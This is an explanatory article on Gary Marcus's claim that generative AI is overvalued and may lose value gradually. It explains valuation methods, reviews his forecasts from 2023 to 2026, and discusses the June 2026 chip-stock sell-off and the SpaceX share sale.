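# Gary Marcus's "Generative AI Fizzle": the claim that AI is overvalued and may lose value piece by piece

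## What it means to call an AI company overvalued

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, introduced the term "Generative AI Fizzle" in his newsletter in late June 2026 to describe AI losing value piece by piece. He argues that investors have paid too much for many things in the industry, but that those things need not all lose value at once.

Generative AI means systems that produce text, code, images or other content. Most of them run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and do tasks. Marcus doubts both the technology and the prices investors pay for AI companies. Calling a company overvalued is the narrower claim that its price today is higher than the worth of the profits its owners can expect later. Anyone can look up the price, but the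 worth of those future profits is always an estimate.

### How expected profits turn into a price

A share entitles its holder to part of a company's future profits. Money due later is worth less than money now, because money now can earn a return in the meantime and money due later may never arrive. Investors who want 10% a year will pay $100 today for $110 due in a year, but only about $39 for $100 due in ten years. Analysts call this adjustment discounting, and the 10% the discount rate or the cost of capital. A discounted cash flow valuation discounts the cash expected in each future year and adds up the results.

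Suppose a company has just earned $1 billion. Its profits will grow fast for ten years, then by 3% a year forever. Its owners can take out the whole profit each year, and they want a return of 10%. The rows below differ only in the growth rate for the first ten years.

| Growth for ten years | Profit in year ten | Value today | Share of value from after year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | $4.0 billion | $36 billion | 64% |
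| 20% a year | $6.2 billion | $52 billion | 68% |
| 25% a year | $9.3 billion | $74 billion | 71% |
| 30% a year | $13.8 billion | $106 billion | 74% |

Few analysts could say with confidence whether a young company will grow at 20% or 25%, yet the difference changes its estimated value by more than 40%. Most of that value also depends on what happens after year ten, and nobody has much evidence about that period. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warns that optimistic assumptions about AI in those later years can badly distort the valuation. Lowering the discount rate from 10% to 9% also raises the value of the company in the second row to about $63 billion.

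The example leaves out the cost of growth, which is important for AI. If a company spends $100 on equipment that earns $5 a year forever, and its investors could get 10% elsewhere, the equipment is worth only $50, so the owners are poorer even though revenue has grown.

In *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, Aswath Damodaran (2026), who teaches corporate finance at New York University (NYU), therefore works from three estimates for each business: the revenue it can reach, the profit margin it will earn there, and the investment it needs on the way. Past accounts help only a little with these estimates when a company is young, and careful people arrive at very different valuations. He valued SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that had absorbed the AI developer xAI, at about $1.3 trillion before its share sale in June 2026, while the research firm Morningstar, in *SpaceX*, valued it at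 $780 billion. A method that allows such different results cannot prove that a price is wrong, but it can bring a buyer "face to face with the assumptions" behind the price, as Damodaran writes in his lecture notes.

He also runs the calculation backwards. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran starts from $2 trillion, the rumored valuation for a share sale by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He assumes a generous after-tax margin of 30% and a 10% cost of capital. Anthropic would then need close to $1.2 trillion in annual revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. The ten-year figure is easy to check. At 10% a year, $2 trillion must grow to about $5.2 trillion in ten years. A 30% margin on $1.2 trillion gives a profit of $360 billion, so the company would have to be worth a little over 14 times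 its profit, an ordinary multiple for a mature business.

For the whole sector, Damodaran assumes a combined price of $5 trillion and a margin of 20%, and calculates that revenue would have to reach $5 trillion in ten years, or more than $8 trillion in fifteen, to justify that price. He does not predict that the industry will fall short, and he admits that he cannot use his framework to determine whether Anthropic is worth $2 trillion. But a disagreement about revenue in 2036 is much easier to resolve than one about whether AI is a bubble.

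### The words for prices

A listed company's shares trade on an exchange, and its market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. An unlisted company has only a private valuation, which investors infer from its latest funding round or share sale. If a fund pays $1 billion for 2% of a start-up, the start-up is valued at $50 billion, although nobody has offered that much for it. That valuation stands until the next deal, so a private company can lose much of its worth without any visible fall in price. This makes it hard to date a decline across an industry where some of the largest firms are still private.

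Many AI companies lose money, so investors can't compare their price with their profit and often use the price-to-sales ratio instead, which is market value divided by yearly revenue. SpaceX's offering was priced at roughly a hundred times revenue. For a buyer to earn 10% a year over ten years on any company bought at that ratio, its revenue must grow about 58-fold, or 50% a year. This assumes that at the end of the ten years the company keeps 30% of revenue as profit and sells for 15 times that profit.

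Even so, Damodaran calls it "lazy and unconvincing" to reject a company just because it loses money or trades at a high multiple of revenue. Investors who follow that rule end up owning mature and declining businesses. He wants critics to say which estimate is wrong, for instance by arguing that the market is smaller than the company thinks or that competition will drive down margins. Marcus's argument meets this standard because it is mostly about margins.

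An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, doesn't necessarily test the company's private valuation. According to Damodaran, the banks that run the sale start from the prices in recent private deals, then usually set the offer price 15 to 20% below what they expect the market to pay. The company may also sell only a small fraction of its shares. In SpaceX's offering, the float, meaning the shares that holders can freely trade, was less than a tenth of the total. When many buyers compete for few shares, the price can stay high for a while, and Morningstar gave the small float as one reason to expect SpaceX's shares to hold up at first.

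People who think a listed company is overvalued can bet against it by short selling. They borrow a share, sell it for, say, $100, and hope to buy it back later for $60, return it and keep the $40, less the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to $300 instead, they lose $200, and their potential loss is unlimited. Short sellers have to be right about timing as well as value. Damodaran thought SpaceX was too expensive at its offer price but would not short it, because market moods shift unpredictably. In *Gary Marcus warns of a 'Generative AI Fizzle' as overvaluation concerns mount*, Marcus repeats the old saying that the market "can remain irrational longer than you can remain solvent." A high price that lasts for months is therefore weak evidence that the price is right.

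A bubble is a period when prices rise far above what future earnings can plausibly justify, and then fall. Someone who calls a company part of a bubble is therefore predicting that its price will fall, as well as claiming that it is overvalued today.

### How a useful, growing company can cost too much

Suppose investors pay $74 billion for the company in the table because they expect it to grow 25% a year, and it grows 20%. Its profits still increase sixfold in ten years. Customers like the product and revenue rises every quarter, but the company was worth $52 billion, so its buyers overpaid by $22 billion. Something like this happens to good companies quite often. Facebook's shares sold for half their offering price a few months after its IPO, and Damodaran thinks they had by then become too cheap. After SpaceX's shares had started trading and climbed, he called it "a great company, but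 at the wrong price" in Excess Returns' *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, an account of a podcast interview.

A useful product can also earn little profit because its customers keep most of the benefit. Marcus's example is airlines, which people depend on but which have struggled to make money for their owners. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports that Marcus applied this comparison to AI in a *Financial Times* article. He expects LLMs to bring "small margins, intense competition, high expenses" and dependence on other companies' hardware, because the developers lack a technical moat, a technological advantage that competitors cannot quickly copy. When several firms sell nearly the same thing, each can win customers by cutting its price, and the gains from better models go to the users.

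Whether that is right depends on how similar the products remain. Damodaran expects the market to split. In the mass market, where products are basic and standardized, the companies with the lowest costs would have the advantage. At the premium end, he thinks developers could have lasting pricing power, especially if they build products around a client's own data, which the client would find hard to move. A firm might also pay extra for a developer it trusts with its secrets. Marcus's airline comparison fits the mass market much better than the premium end, but the large valuations depend on the premium end.

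An industry can be overvalued even when no single price looks absurd. For example, five developers might each have a price that makes sense only if the company wins 40% of the market. Any one of them might do so, but together they would need 200% of the market. Damodaran and his co-author Brad Cornell call this the "big market delusion", and they trace it to the overconfidence of founders and venture capitalists who all see the same large opportunity. Damodaran told Excess Returns that he expects a correction for AI companies as a group, with a few big winners among them.

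### Who pays whom

Money comes into the AI business from users. Some pay model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Others pay application companies, which sell tools such as coding assistants and pay a model developer whenever a tool uses the developer's model.

The developers have two large computing costs: training, which produces a model, and inference, which produces each answer. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop, and argues that the two costs leave very little room for profit. The $10 billion is an investment if the developer can sell the model for years, but it is closer to a running cost if rivals catch up within months.

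Developers get computing power from two kinds of supplier. Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are the few companies that run very large cloud data centers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, are newer companies that rent out AI computing power and often borrow money to build it. Both pay chipmakers, above all Nvidia, as well as builders and power companies. According to Ma, the hyperscalers were on course to spend more than $700 billion on data centers, chips and other infrastructure in 2026.

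The short seller Jim Chanos, who gains when prices fall, describes an AI data center as an equipment leasing business whose owner buys chips from Nvidia and rents them out. He made the comparison in a conversation with Marcus, which Long Yue (龙玥) summarized in *“AI空头”思考* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Chanos estimates that the return on the hyperscalers' new investment peaked in 2024 and, on its current path, will fall below the cost of capital by mid-2027. The hyperscalers would then be in the position of the company that spent $100 on an asset worth less.

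The layers overlap a good deal. Microsoft rents out data centers and sells an AI assistant, Copilot, for which it has considered using cheap Chinese models. SpaceX develops its own models and leases a computing center to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Damodaran likens this to a manufacturer that plans to conquer a market while renting most of its factory to its rivals.

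Some money also flows from suppliers to their customers through supplier financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to the companies that buy its products. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's hardware, the chipmaker books $1 billion in sales before any user has paid for anything. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, calls Nvidia the "bank" behind the boom for this reason. Most of Nvidia's sales are its customers' capital spending, however they fund it, so its profits can be large and real while it remains unclear whether the data centers will earn back their cost.

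### Gary Marcus

Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at NYU. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and later co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI. Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, calls him one of the best-known skeptics of generative AI. Marcus grants that LLMs are useful for coding and brainstorming, but he told the news agency AFP in 2025 that nobody would make much money from them (*Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, The Star). He favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and has written that a more reliable kind of AI could someday be a trillion-dollar annual market.

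In his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, Marcus gives his opinions. He wrote in November 2026 that it "sure looks like the bubble has finally popped", a judgment that readers have to test against share prices and company accounts. He does not offer the newsletter as investment advice, and his essay on the Fizzle includes a disclaimer that he gives no stock picks.

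## August 2023 to early June 2026: Marcus's earlier warnings about the finances of generative AI

Marcus made a financial case against generative AI for almost three years before he coined the term Fizzle. He began with *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, published on August 13, 2023. At the time, investors valued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at $29 billion. Marcus had heard that revenue from generative AI was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while the valuations were based on expected markets worth trillions. He wrote that revenue could grow a thousandfold, but he saw no reason to assume it would.

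Most generative AI revenue came from people who used the models to write code or text. Marcus expected programmers to stay, because they can find and fix the errors, and marketers to keep using the models for cheap copy. He was less sure that other users would stay, since a judge had already rebuked a lawyer who relied on ChatGPT for legal research. Web search was the only other use that seemed commercially compelling to him, but hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present as fact, were a serious obstacle there. He concluded that if developers couldn't fix them, generative AI "probably isn't going to make a trillion dollars a year".

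Two days later he posted a follow-up, *What exactly are the economics of AI?* According to Best of AI's summary (2023), he wrote that OpenAI might still do well because its costs could fall, Microsoft could support it, or it could find a profitable use. Marcus recalled in November 2026 that he had also warned in the follow-up of price wars, because every developer was training on very similar data with very similar techniques.

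He made that argument at more length in January 2024, in *OpenAI's Got 9.9 Problems, and Twitch Ain't One*. He argued that LLMs might quickly become commodities, products so alike that buyers choose mainly by price. Training costs were also climbing, from tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 to a rumored billion for GPT-5. He wrote that profits might stay "elusive, or modest at best".

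### What customers will pay for an unreliable product

Marcus's argument starts from his technical claim that LLMs cannot be reliable without a world model, an internal representation of the things the text is about. In January 2024 he cited a Stanford study in which leading models hallucinated on 69% to 88% of specific legal questions. Developers could prove him wrong by building models that make far fewer mistakes, with or without a world model in his sense.

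How much a customer will pay for answers that are sometimes wrong depends on the cost of checking them as well as the error rate. Suppose a firm pays someone $100 to do a task. A model can attempt it for almost nothing, but one attempt in five fails, and then the person has to do the task after all. If checking each attempt costs $10, the firm saves $70 on average. If checking costs $80, as it might for a legal brief in which somebody must look up every citation, the firm saves nothing, even though the model's error rate is the same.

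Programmers can check code fairly easily by running it, which fits Marcus's view that they would keep using generative AI. But he also thought coding and copywriting were nowhere near enough to support the valuations. That was a guess about market size, and it was the weakest part of the 2023 essay. He later called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the biggest AI innovation of the last few years.

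### What competition leaves for the developers

Whether rivals can copy a model is again mostly a technical question. In late 2023 Marcus pointed out that Elon Musk's Grok had reproduced much of OpenAI's work within a few months. Investors were then considering valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Marcus replied that even if its 750 engineers were worth $10 million each, they would come to only $7.5 billion. This is a poor way to value the company, because it leaves out what future customers will pay, but it illustrates how a competitor could hire similar people and build a similar product.

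Later evidence mostly supported him on copying. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index on the gap between proprietary models and open ones, which anyone can download. On a leaderboard where users compare chatbots, that gap shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year.

The argument that this leads to a price war is weaker. Similar scores don't make two products interchangeable, and one of Marcus's readers objected that the name "ChatGPT" was itself a moat because people turned to it by default. The cost of training may also protect the developers that can afford it. If a competitive model costs a billion dollars, few companies will attempt one, and competition among a few sellers doesn't always eliminate their profits.

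Even a real price war wouldn't necessarily shrink the business, because people find more uses for cheaper products. In the invented figures below, a developer's price falls by at least 90% while use grows twentyfold.

| Case | Price per answer | Running cost per answer | Answers sold | Revenue | Training cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price war | $1.00 | $0.60 | 100 million | $100 million | $20 million | $20 million profit |
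| Running costs fall as fast as prices | $0.10 | $0.06 | 2 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $30 million profit |
| Prices fall faster than running costs | $0.07 | $0.06 | 2 billion | $140 million | $50 million | $30 million loss |
| Training becomes much dearer | $0.10 | $0.06 | 2 billion | $200 million | $120 million | $40 million loss |

Revenue rises in every case, so neither falling prices nor rising revenue can settle the dispute. For Marcus to be right, training has to use up most or all of the revenue left after running costs. That can happen because prices fall faster than running costs, or because training becomes much more expensive. The website Mind Matters (2025) gives one reason running costs have been slow to fall. The price of a token, the small unit of text that models process, has fallen a lot, but users want more accurate answers, and the newer reasoning models use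 many more tokens to produce them.

In June 2026, news came out that OpenAI was considering "drastic" price cuts. In *OpenAI is pondering "drastic" price cuts*, Marcus called this a sign of weakness and said it matched his January 2024 essay completely. It does match what he wrote about prices, but a developer whose costs were falling quickly might also cut prices to win more customers.

Marcus often presents the unreliability of generative AI and the lack of a moat together, but they are separate reasons to expect low profits. A flawed model could earn a great deal if only one company knew how to make it. More reliable models would address only part of his case, because even a perfectly reliable model would earn little if five companies sold it at cost.

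### The forecasts and what valuations did next

This reasoning doesn't establish when AI would lose value, and Marcus gave no date in August 2023. He wrote that the field, at its current valuations, could come to "a fairly swift end", that OpenAI could have a hard time justifying its $29 billion valuation, and that shares in Microsoft and Nvidia might fall. Eleven days later, in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, he wrote that it might be too soon to declare victory, but he thought the early signs supported his view. One was a survey in which 28% of respondents had taken an AI project to full scale across their organization, while 31% were still running pilots or trials.

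OpenAI's rumored valuation nevertheless roughly tripled, reaching $86 billion by January 2024. Marcus guessed then that the company would survive but that its valuation, and those of some of its peers, "may drop, sharply". He also thought the technology might reach a plateau that year or the next, because developers had already used most of the good training data. When Meta began giving away models of similar quality, Marcus asked how OpenAI could survive.

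Marcus made his boldest forecast in August 2024. He had just sent *WIRED* an article predicting that the bubble would collapse in 2025, but in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* he said he had got the year wrong. He wrote that the collapse was "days or weeks from now, not months", and likely before the end of 2024. He used "collapse" to mean that investors might stop providing money at the same rate and that companies valued at billions of dollars might fold.

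This was also his most testable forecast, and it failed. On September 25, in a post that Mind Matters (2024) reproduces, Marcus complained that people were valuing OpenAI at $150 billion despite a $5 billion operating loss. The version he had sent to *WIRED* also failed, since OpenAI ended 2025 valued at half a trillion dollars, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*

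He had more success in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released r1, a model it had trained unusually cheaply. Nvidia's shares fell, and Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) that he had predicted the correction the day before. He thought price wars threatened OpenAI and Anthropic more than Nvidia, because people would still need chips. This refined the view in his 2023 essay that the whole industry would suffer together.

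Two months later he thought the bubble might already be deflating. In *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, dated March 27, 2025, he noted that Nvidia was down 17.75% for the year and that Microsoft seemed to be pulling out of data center contracts. He also wrote that LLMs might end up bringing in $30 or $40 billion and could cost two or three times that to run.

Marcus was wrong about the shares. Nvidia and the hyperscalers went on to lead what Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'*, calls a year-long "melt-up". He was also wrong about revenue, which was well above his estimate by 2026, although high revenue doesn't rule out the losses he expected.

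In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, a software and cloud company. Oracle's shares rose nearly 50% in a week, taking its market value close to $1 trillion. A few weeks before the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said there might be a bubble in the private markets, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the 'AI bubble'* (2025).

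Marcus responded in *Peak bubble* that OpenAI had nowhere near $300 billion and, by its own projection, would make no profit until 2030. He added that Oracle had neither the chips it needed to fulfill the contract nor the cash to buy them. He also quoted an investor who pointed out that if Oracle was going to win all this business, its competitors should lose it, yet most of their shares had risen too, CoreWeave's by 20%. This is an example of Damodaran's "big market delusion" among listed companies.

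This time Marcus said he didn't know when the bubble would end, but he had picked a good target. By December investors had turned against both Oracle and CoreWeave, which had borrowed to keep up with richer rivals. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025) that the bubble "was always Oracle and CoreWeave and to some extent OpenAI". He welcomed their fall as a sign that the market was becoming more rational. By Marcus's count, Oracle was down around 61% in November 2026.

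As a forecast for the sector, though, "peak bubble" was far too early. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SuperFreshAI's *AI Pulsewire*. That valuation is about 29 times the one Marcus had questioned in 2023.

In December 2025, in "The AI bubble is all over now, baby", Marcus predicted that the bubble would probably collapse in 2026, but said he didn't know whether this would happen "suddenly, or gradually". This was already close to the idea of a fizzle. It also made his forecast harder to refute, because a gradual decline can resemble an ordinary downturn for a long time. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, set several records in the spring of 2026, led by technology shares.

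Up to that point, Marcus had been much better at describing how developers would compete than at predicting when investors would care. He admitted this weakness in November 2026. If it had been possible to short OpenAI's shares in August 2024, anyone who did so would have lost several times their stake.

### The sell-off of June 5, 2026

Friday, June 5 looked more like the day he had been waiting for. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 4.2%, and the S&P 500 fell 2.6%. *Wall Street tumbles as strong jobs data sparks rate fears* (2026), a Reuters story published by Profit, reports that chip companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value and that their index had its worst day since March 2020. *Markets have worst day since October as tech stocks lead the way* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 6.2%, the chip designer Broadcom 7.9% and the memory maker Micron 13.3%.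 Meta fell 5.5% after a report that it might sell new shares to pay for AI infrastructure.

The rival explanation is that the fall had more to do with interest rates than with AI. That morning the US government had reported 172,000 new jobs in May, nearly double the forecasts. Investors gave up hope that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would cut rates, and many began to expect an increase. Higher rates raise the discount rate and hurt companies that borrow heavily to build data centers, so they should hit AI shares hardest even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

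But the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by only 0.055 percentage points. In the earlier valuation example, adding that much to the discount rate takes about 1% off the value of the imaginary company whose profits grow by 20% a year. The two-year yield rose more, by 0.12 points, which would take off about 2%. Nvidia's shares fell much further than that, and Micron's fell further still. Troise and Veiga also report that rising and falling shares in the S&P 500 were not far from evenly split, which would be strange if interest rates alone explained the falls.

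The timing also supports this. Ma (2026), in *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath as fears of Fed rate hikes*, traces the sell-off to the evening of Wednesday, June 3, when Broadcom gave a disappointing forecast. Investors began selling on Thursday, before the jobs report came out and made the sell-off worse.

Interest rates explain part of the fall in chip shares, and doubts about AI are not the only possible explanation for the rest. Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at the bank Wells Fargo, blamed "positioning rather than fundamentals" in Michael West Media's *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips stocks slide*. He thought investors had bought too many chip shares too quickly, so a piece of bad news was enough to make them sell some. He didn't expect the rise in chip shares to be over.

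Lichtenberg summarizes a more worrying analysis that Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, had published two days before the sell-off. Since 1985, analysts have on average predicted that the profits of S&P 500 companies would grow about 13% a year, but actual growth has been closer to 7%. Over five years, that difference would leave profits 24% below the forecast. Lamont cites research showing that investors are most prone to overestimate growth when profits are already growing well, and he expected them to be disappointed as they were after the technology bubble of the late 1990s. His warning doesn't depend on hallucinations or moats, so it could be right even if Marcus is mistaken about the technology.

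The selling resumed the following week without another jobs report to set it off. BNN Bloomberg's *Another sell-off for AI stocks drags Wall Street sharply lower* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 was down 2.1% at one point on Tuesday, June 9, with AI shares again leading the decline. The index fell another 1.6% on Wednesday, returning to its early May level, according to The Daily News' *Sell-off for AI stocks knocks Wall Street back* (2026). The loss of about a month of gains was much smaller than the collapse Marcus had predicted in 2024.

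Much of *AI's Black Friday*, Marcus's post about that Friday, concerns Musk, whose company SpaceX was leasing 110,000 AI chips to Google on top of 220,000 to Anthropic. Marcus argued that Musk would surely keep the chips for himself if more computing power were all that AI needed, or if artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) were close. This is a fair point about SpaceX's own models, but Google and Anthropic were paying for the chips and presumably expected to make good use of them. The leases are better evidence that SpaceX was falling behind than that the industry had too much computing power.

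In the comments under Marcus's post, one reader attributed the day's move to interest rates, called it "unrelated to AI" and said prices might bounce back on Monday. Another complained that skeptics lose for months and then "come out of the woodwork" whenever prices fall.

That complaint isn't quite fair to Marcus. He published the dud essay when Microsoft's shares had risen by nearly half in a year and Nvidia's by even more, and he wrote "Peak bubble" in one of the best weeks Oracle ever had. The complaint fits his posts of March 2025 and June 2026 better, since in both he treated a recent fall as a sign that the end had begun. He also warns so often that some of his warnings are bound to come shortly before a fall, so a single bad Friday is weak evidence about his judgment.

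The same reader proposed a better test, which was to wait for the companies' earnings reports to show weakness. That was easy for Nvidia or Microsoft. But Marcus's argument is mainly about the model developers, and in early June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still private and did not have to publish earnings reports.

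## June 2026: the SpaceX share sale and the comparison with tulip mania

In February 2026, the rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to Briefs Finance's *Yann LeCun Just Called Elon Musk's xAI 'Kind Of A Failure'* (2026). On May 20, SpaceX filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to potential shareholders. The filing disclosed xAI's finances as part of SpaceX's.

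SpaceX's business was smaller than many people had expected. The company lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue. The table below compares each division's results, from an analysis by the venture investor Tunguz, with the market size SpaceX forecast for it, from Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Starlink is the company's satellite internet service, and the AI division includes the social network X.

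| Division | Revenue in 2025 | Operating result | Capital spending | Forecast market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Space | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion | $370 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion | $26.5 trillion |

The last column adds up to about $28.5 trillion, which SpaceX called "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", according to Fortune (2026). A total addressable market is all that customers might one day spend on a kind of product, from any seller. SpaceX's figure is nearly as large as the yearly output of the US economy. AI makes up 93% of it, although the AI division brought in only 17% of SpaceX's revenue. Damodaran called the figure a "hallucination".

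In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division accounted for $7.7 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, and the company's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion. At that pace the rest would have lasted less than half a year. Buyers of the shares were therefore paying largely for an AI business that SpaceX had yet to build, which makes the sale relevant to whether AI is overvalued.

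### Ninety-four times sales

SpaceX was hoping for a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, or 94 times its 2025 revenue. Large American companies as a group sell for about 3.4 times revenue. For SpaceX to reach that ratio in ten years at the same market value, its revenue would have to grow almost 28-fold, or 39% a year, to about $515 billion. That is well above Microsoft's revenue, which the economist Paul Krugman puts at $318 billion in *Hype and Glory*. Nvidia's revenue has grown faster than 39% a year over a decade, but it started from about $5 billion.

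The ratio of 3.4 is a rough benchmark, and a company still growing quickly in 2035 would deserve a higher one. Doubling it to 6.8 lowers SpaceX's required growth to 30% a year. But the calculation understates the growth needed in another way, because it assumes buyers earn no return for ten years. A return of 10% a year would require revenue of more than $1.3 trillion.

Starlink alone can't plausibly bring in $515 billion a year. Its subscribers doubled in 2025 to 8.9 million and reached 10.3 million by the end of March 2026, but by then the average subscriber paid $66 a month, down from $99 in 2023. At $66 a month, Starlink would need about 650 million subscribers to reach that revenue.

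A fairer complaint about the ratio of 94 is that it is based on past revenue. Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's computing center is worth $15 billion a year, and Google has agreed to pay $30 billion for computing through mid-2029. Together the deals are worth about $25 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Adding that to the 2025 revenue lowers the ratio from 94 to 40.

Investors don't usually pay 40 times sales for a business that rents out chips. In a June 22 post reproduced in *Gary Marcus on SpaceX* (Kass, 2026), Marcus described SpaceX as "CoreWeave with a bigger budget and a satellite company thrown in". Investors had turned against CoreWeave six months earlier because of its debts. The comparison is unfair to Starlink, which makes good money, but it fits the AI division fairly well, because the contracts that would raise that division's revenue most were leases to competitors.

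### The first two weeks of trading

SpaceX went public on Friday, June 12, selling shares at $135 each. The IPO was the largest to date, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Nusca (2026) in *The SpaceX IPO is not the market savior it seems*. The blog post *SpaceX, the Force-Fed Valuation, and the AI-Lab Echo* traces its valuation as a private company from about $210 billion in mid-2024 to about $800 billion in December 2025, through twice-yearly sales of insiders' shares.

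SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to Big Technology's *SpaceX’s Valuation Is Crazy. Maybe That's A Feature?*. On Tuesday, June 16, the third day of trading, the shares reached a high of $225.64, two-thirds above the offer price. That made the company worth nearly $3 trillion, almost 160 times its 2025 revenue. By the close on June 26, the shares had fallen to $153.23, according to Miami Herald's *Wall Street billionaire Jeremy Grantham calls SpaceX a 'fabulous BS story'*. The 32% drop from that high reduced the company's market value by about $950 billion. SpaceX reportedly lost about $600 billion of that in one day, which would be more than 60% of the decline.

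Few people had lost that money. At $135 a share, $75 billion buys about 556 million shares, and SpaceX had about 13.1 billion, so the public held roughly 4% of the company. A $72 fall on those shares comes to $40 billion. The other $900 billion or so was paper wealth that Musk and other existing shareholders had held for less than two weeks, and most of them couldn't yet sell. People who bought at the offer price were still 13% ahead on June 26, while those who bought at the very top needed a 47% rise to break even.

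A small float can push a price up because the keenest buyers set it. Imagine a company with 100 shares and 100 possible buyers who want one share each. The keenest would pay $200, the next $199, and so on down to $101. If the company sells only five shares, the price can settle at $196, which values the whole company at $19,600. If it sells all 100, the price has to drop to $101 to find enough buyers, which values the company at $10,100, even though each buyer would pay the same amount in both cases.

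Short sellers bring the price down by adding to the supply. If pessimists borrow 20 shares and sell them, buyers have to absorb 25 shares instead of five, and the price falls to $176. But short sellers need someone to lend them shares, and with a small float there are few to borrow.

A case from March 2000 suggests how far this can go. The network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and kept nearly all the rest. Palm's shares rose so much on their first day that 3Com's stake in Palm was worth more than the whole of 3Com, even though 3Com also had cash and other businesses. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), the economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler blamed this mismatch on the difficulty of shorting Palm.

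SpaceX's share price fits this explanation. According to *SpaceX, the Force-Fed Valuation, and the AI-Lab Echo*, options on the shares began trading on June 17, the day after the high, and the price fell by about 20% once people could bet against it more easily. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The dealer who sells the put often shorts the share as protection, which adds to the supply. The timing could still be a coincidence, because early buyers taking profits would also have pushed the price down. Some well-known pessimists also chose not to bet against SpaceX. Michael Burry, who had bet against the American housing market before 2008, studied such a bet and decided against it.

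UnHerd (2026) reported that Nasdaq and Russell had indicated before the sale that they would add SpaceX to their indexes unusually quickly. SpaceX was due to join the Nasdaq-100 on July 7. Funds that copy an index have to buy its shares regardless of price, so other investors had a reason to buy first. Sales by early holders could offset this buying, because the agreements that temporarily stopped them from selling, called lock-ups, were due to expire on about $800 billion of shares by October.

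So few SpaceX shares were in circulation that neither the June 16 high nor the fall that followed is strong evidence of what most investors thought the company was worth. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that those who had called the company overvalued were right.

### The arguments over the price

Krugman published his attack on June 17. At the previous day's close, the market valued SpaceX at slightly more than Amazon and almost as much as Microsoft. Microsoft had earned $125 billion in 2025 and Amazon $78 billion. He called SpaceX a $2.75 trillion meme stock, a share that people buy because it's popular and they expect others to keep buying it. He thought investors were betting on Musk's reputation as an inventor and perhaps on his ties to President Trump, and he compared this with the rise and fall of Bitcoin after the 2024 election.

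Comparing one year's profits isn't much of an argument against a young company, for the reasons Damodaran gives. Krugman's point about Starlink is better because it challenges a specific estimate. He cites an analyst's calculation that the IPO's values for Starlink imply it will eventually have 80% of the world's internet service market. Krugman says this is not remotely possible, and it's hard to disagree, since most people in cities can already get cheaper cable or mobile service.

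Steve Eisman, another investor who bet against American housing before 2008, told Tully (2026), in *Big Short legend Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI*, that SpaceX had about as much revenue as the company that makes Froot Loops, and that no company of any size had ever sold for more than 100 times revenue. Palantir, a data analysis company known for its expensive shares, sold for 50 times revenue. Eisman also challenged SpaceX's market forecast, more than 90% of which depended on AI. He considered Grok a third-tier product and argued that AI has no moats, because customers move from ChatGPT to Gemini to Claude.

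This is close to Marcus's argument, but Eisman draws a narrower conclusion. He would avoid companies that sell AI services and buy their suppliers, such as Nvidia and the networking companies Arista and Cisco, whose products are harder to replace. He did not predict where SpaceX's shares would go, because "a lot of things can be ridiculous for a long time."

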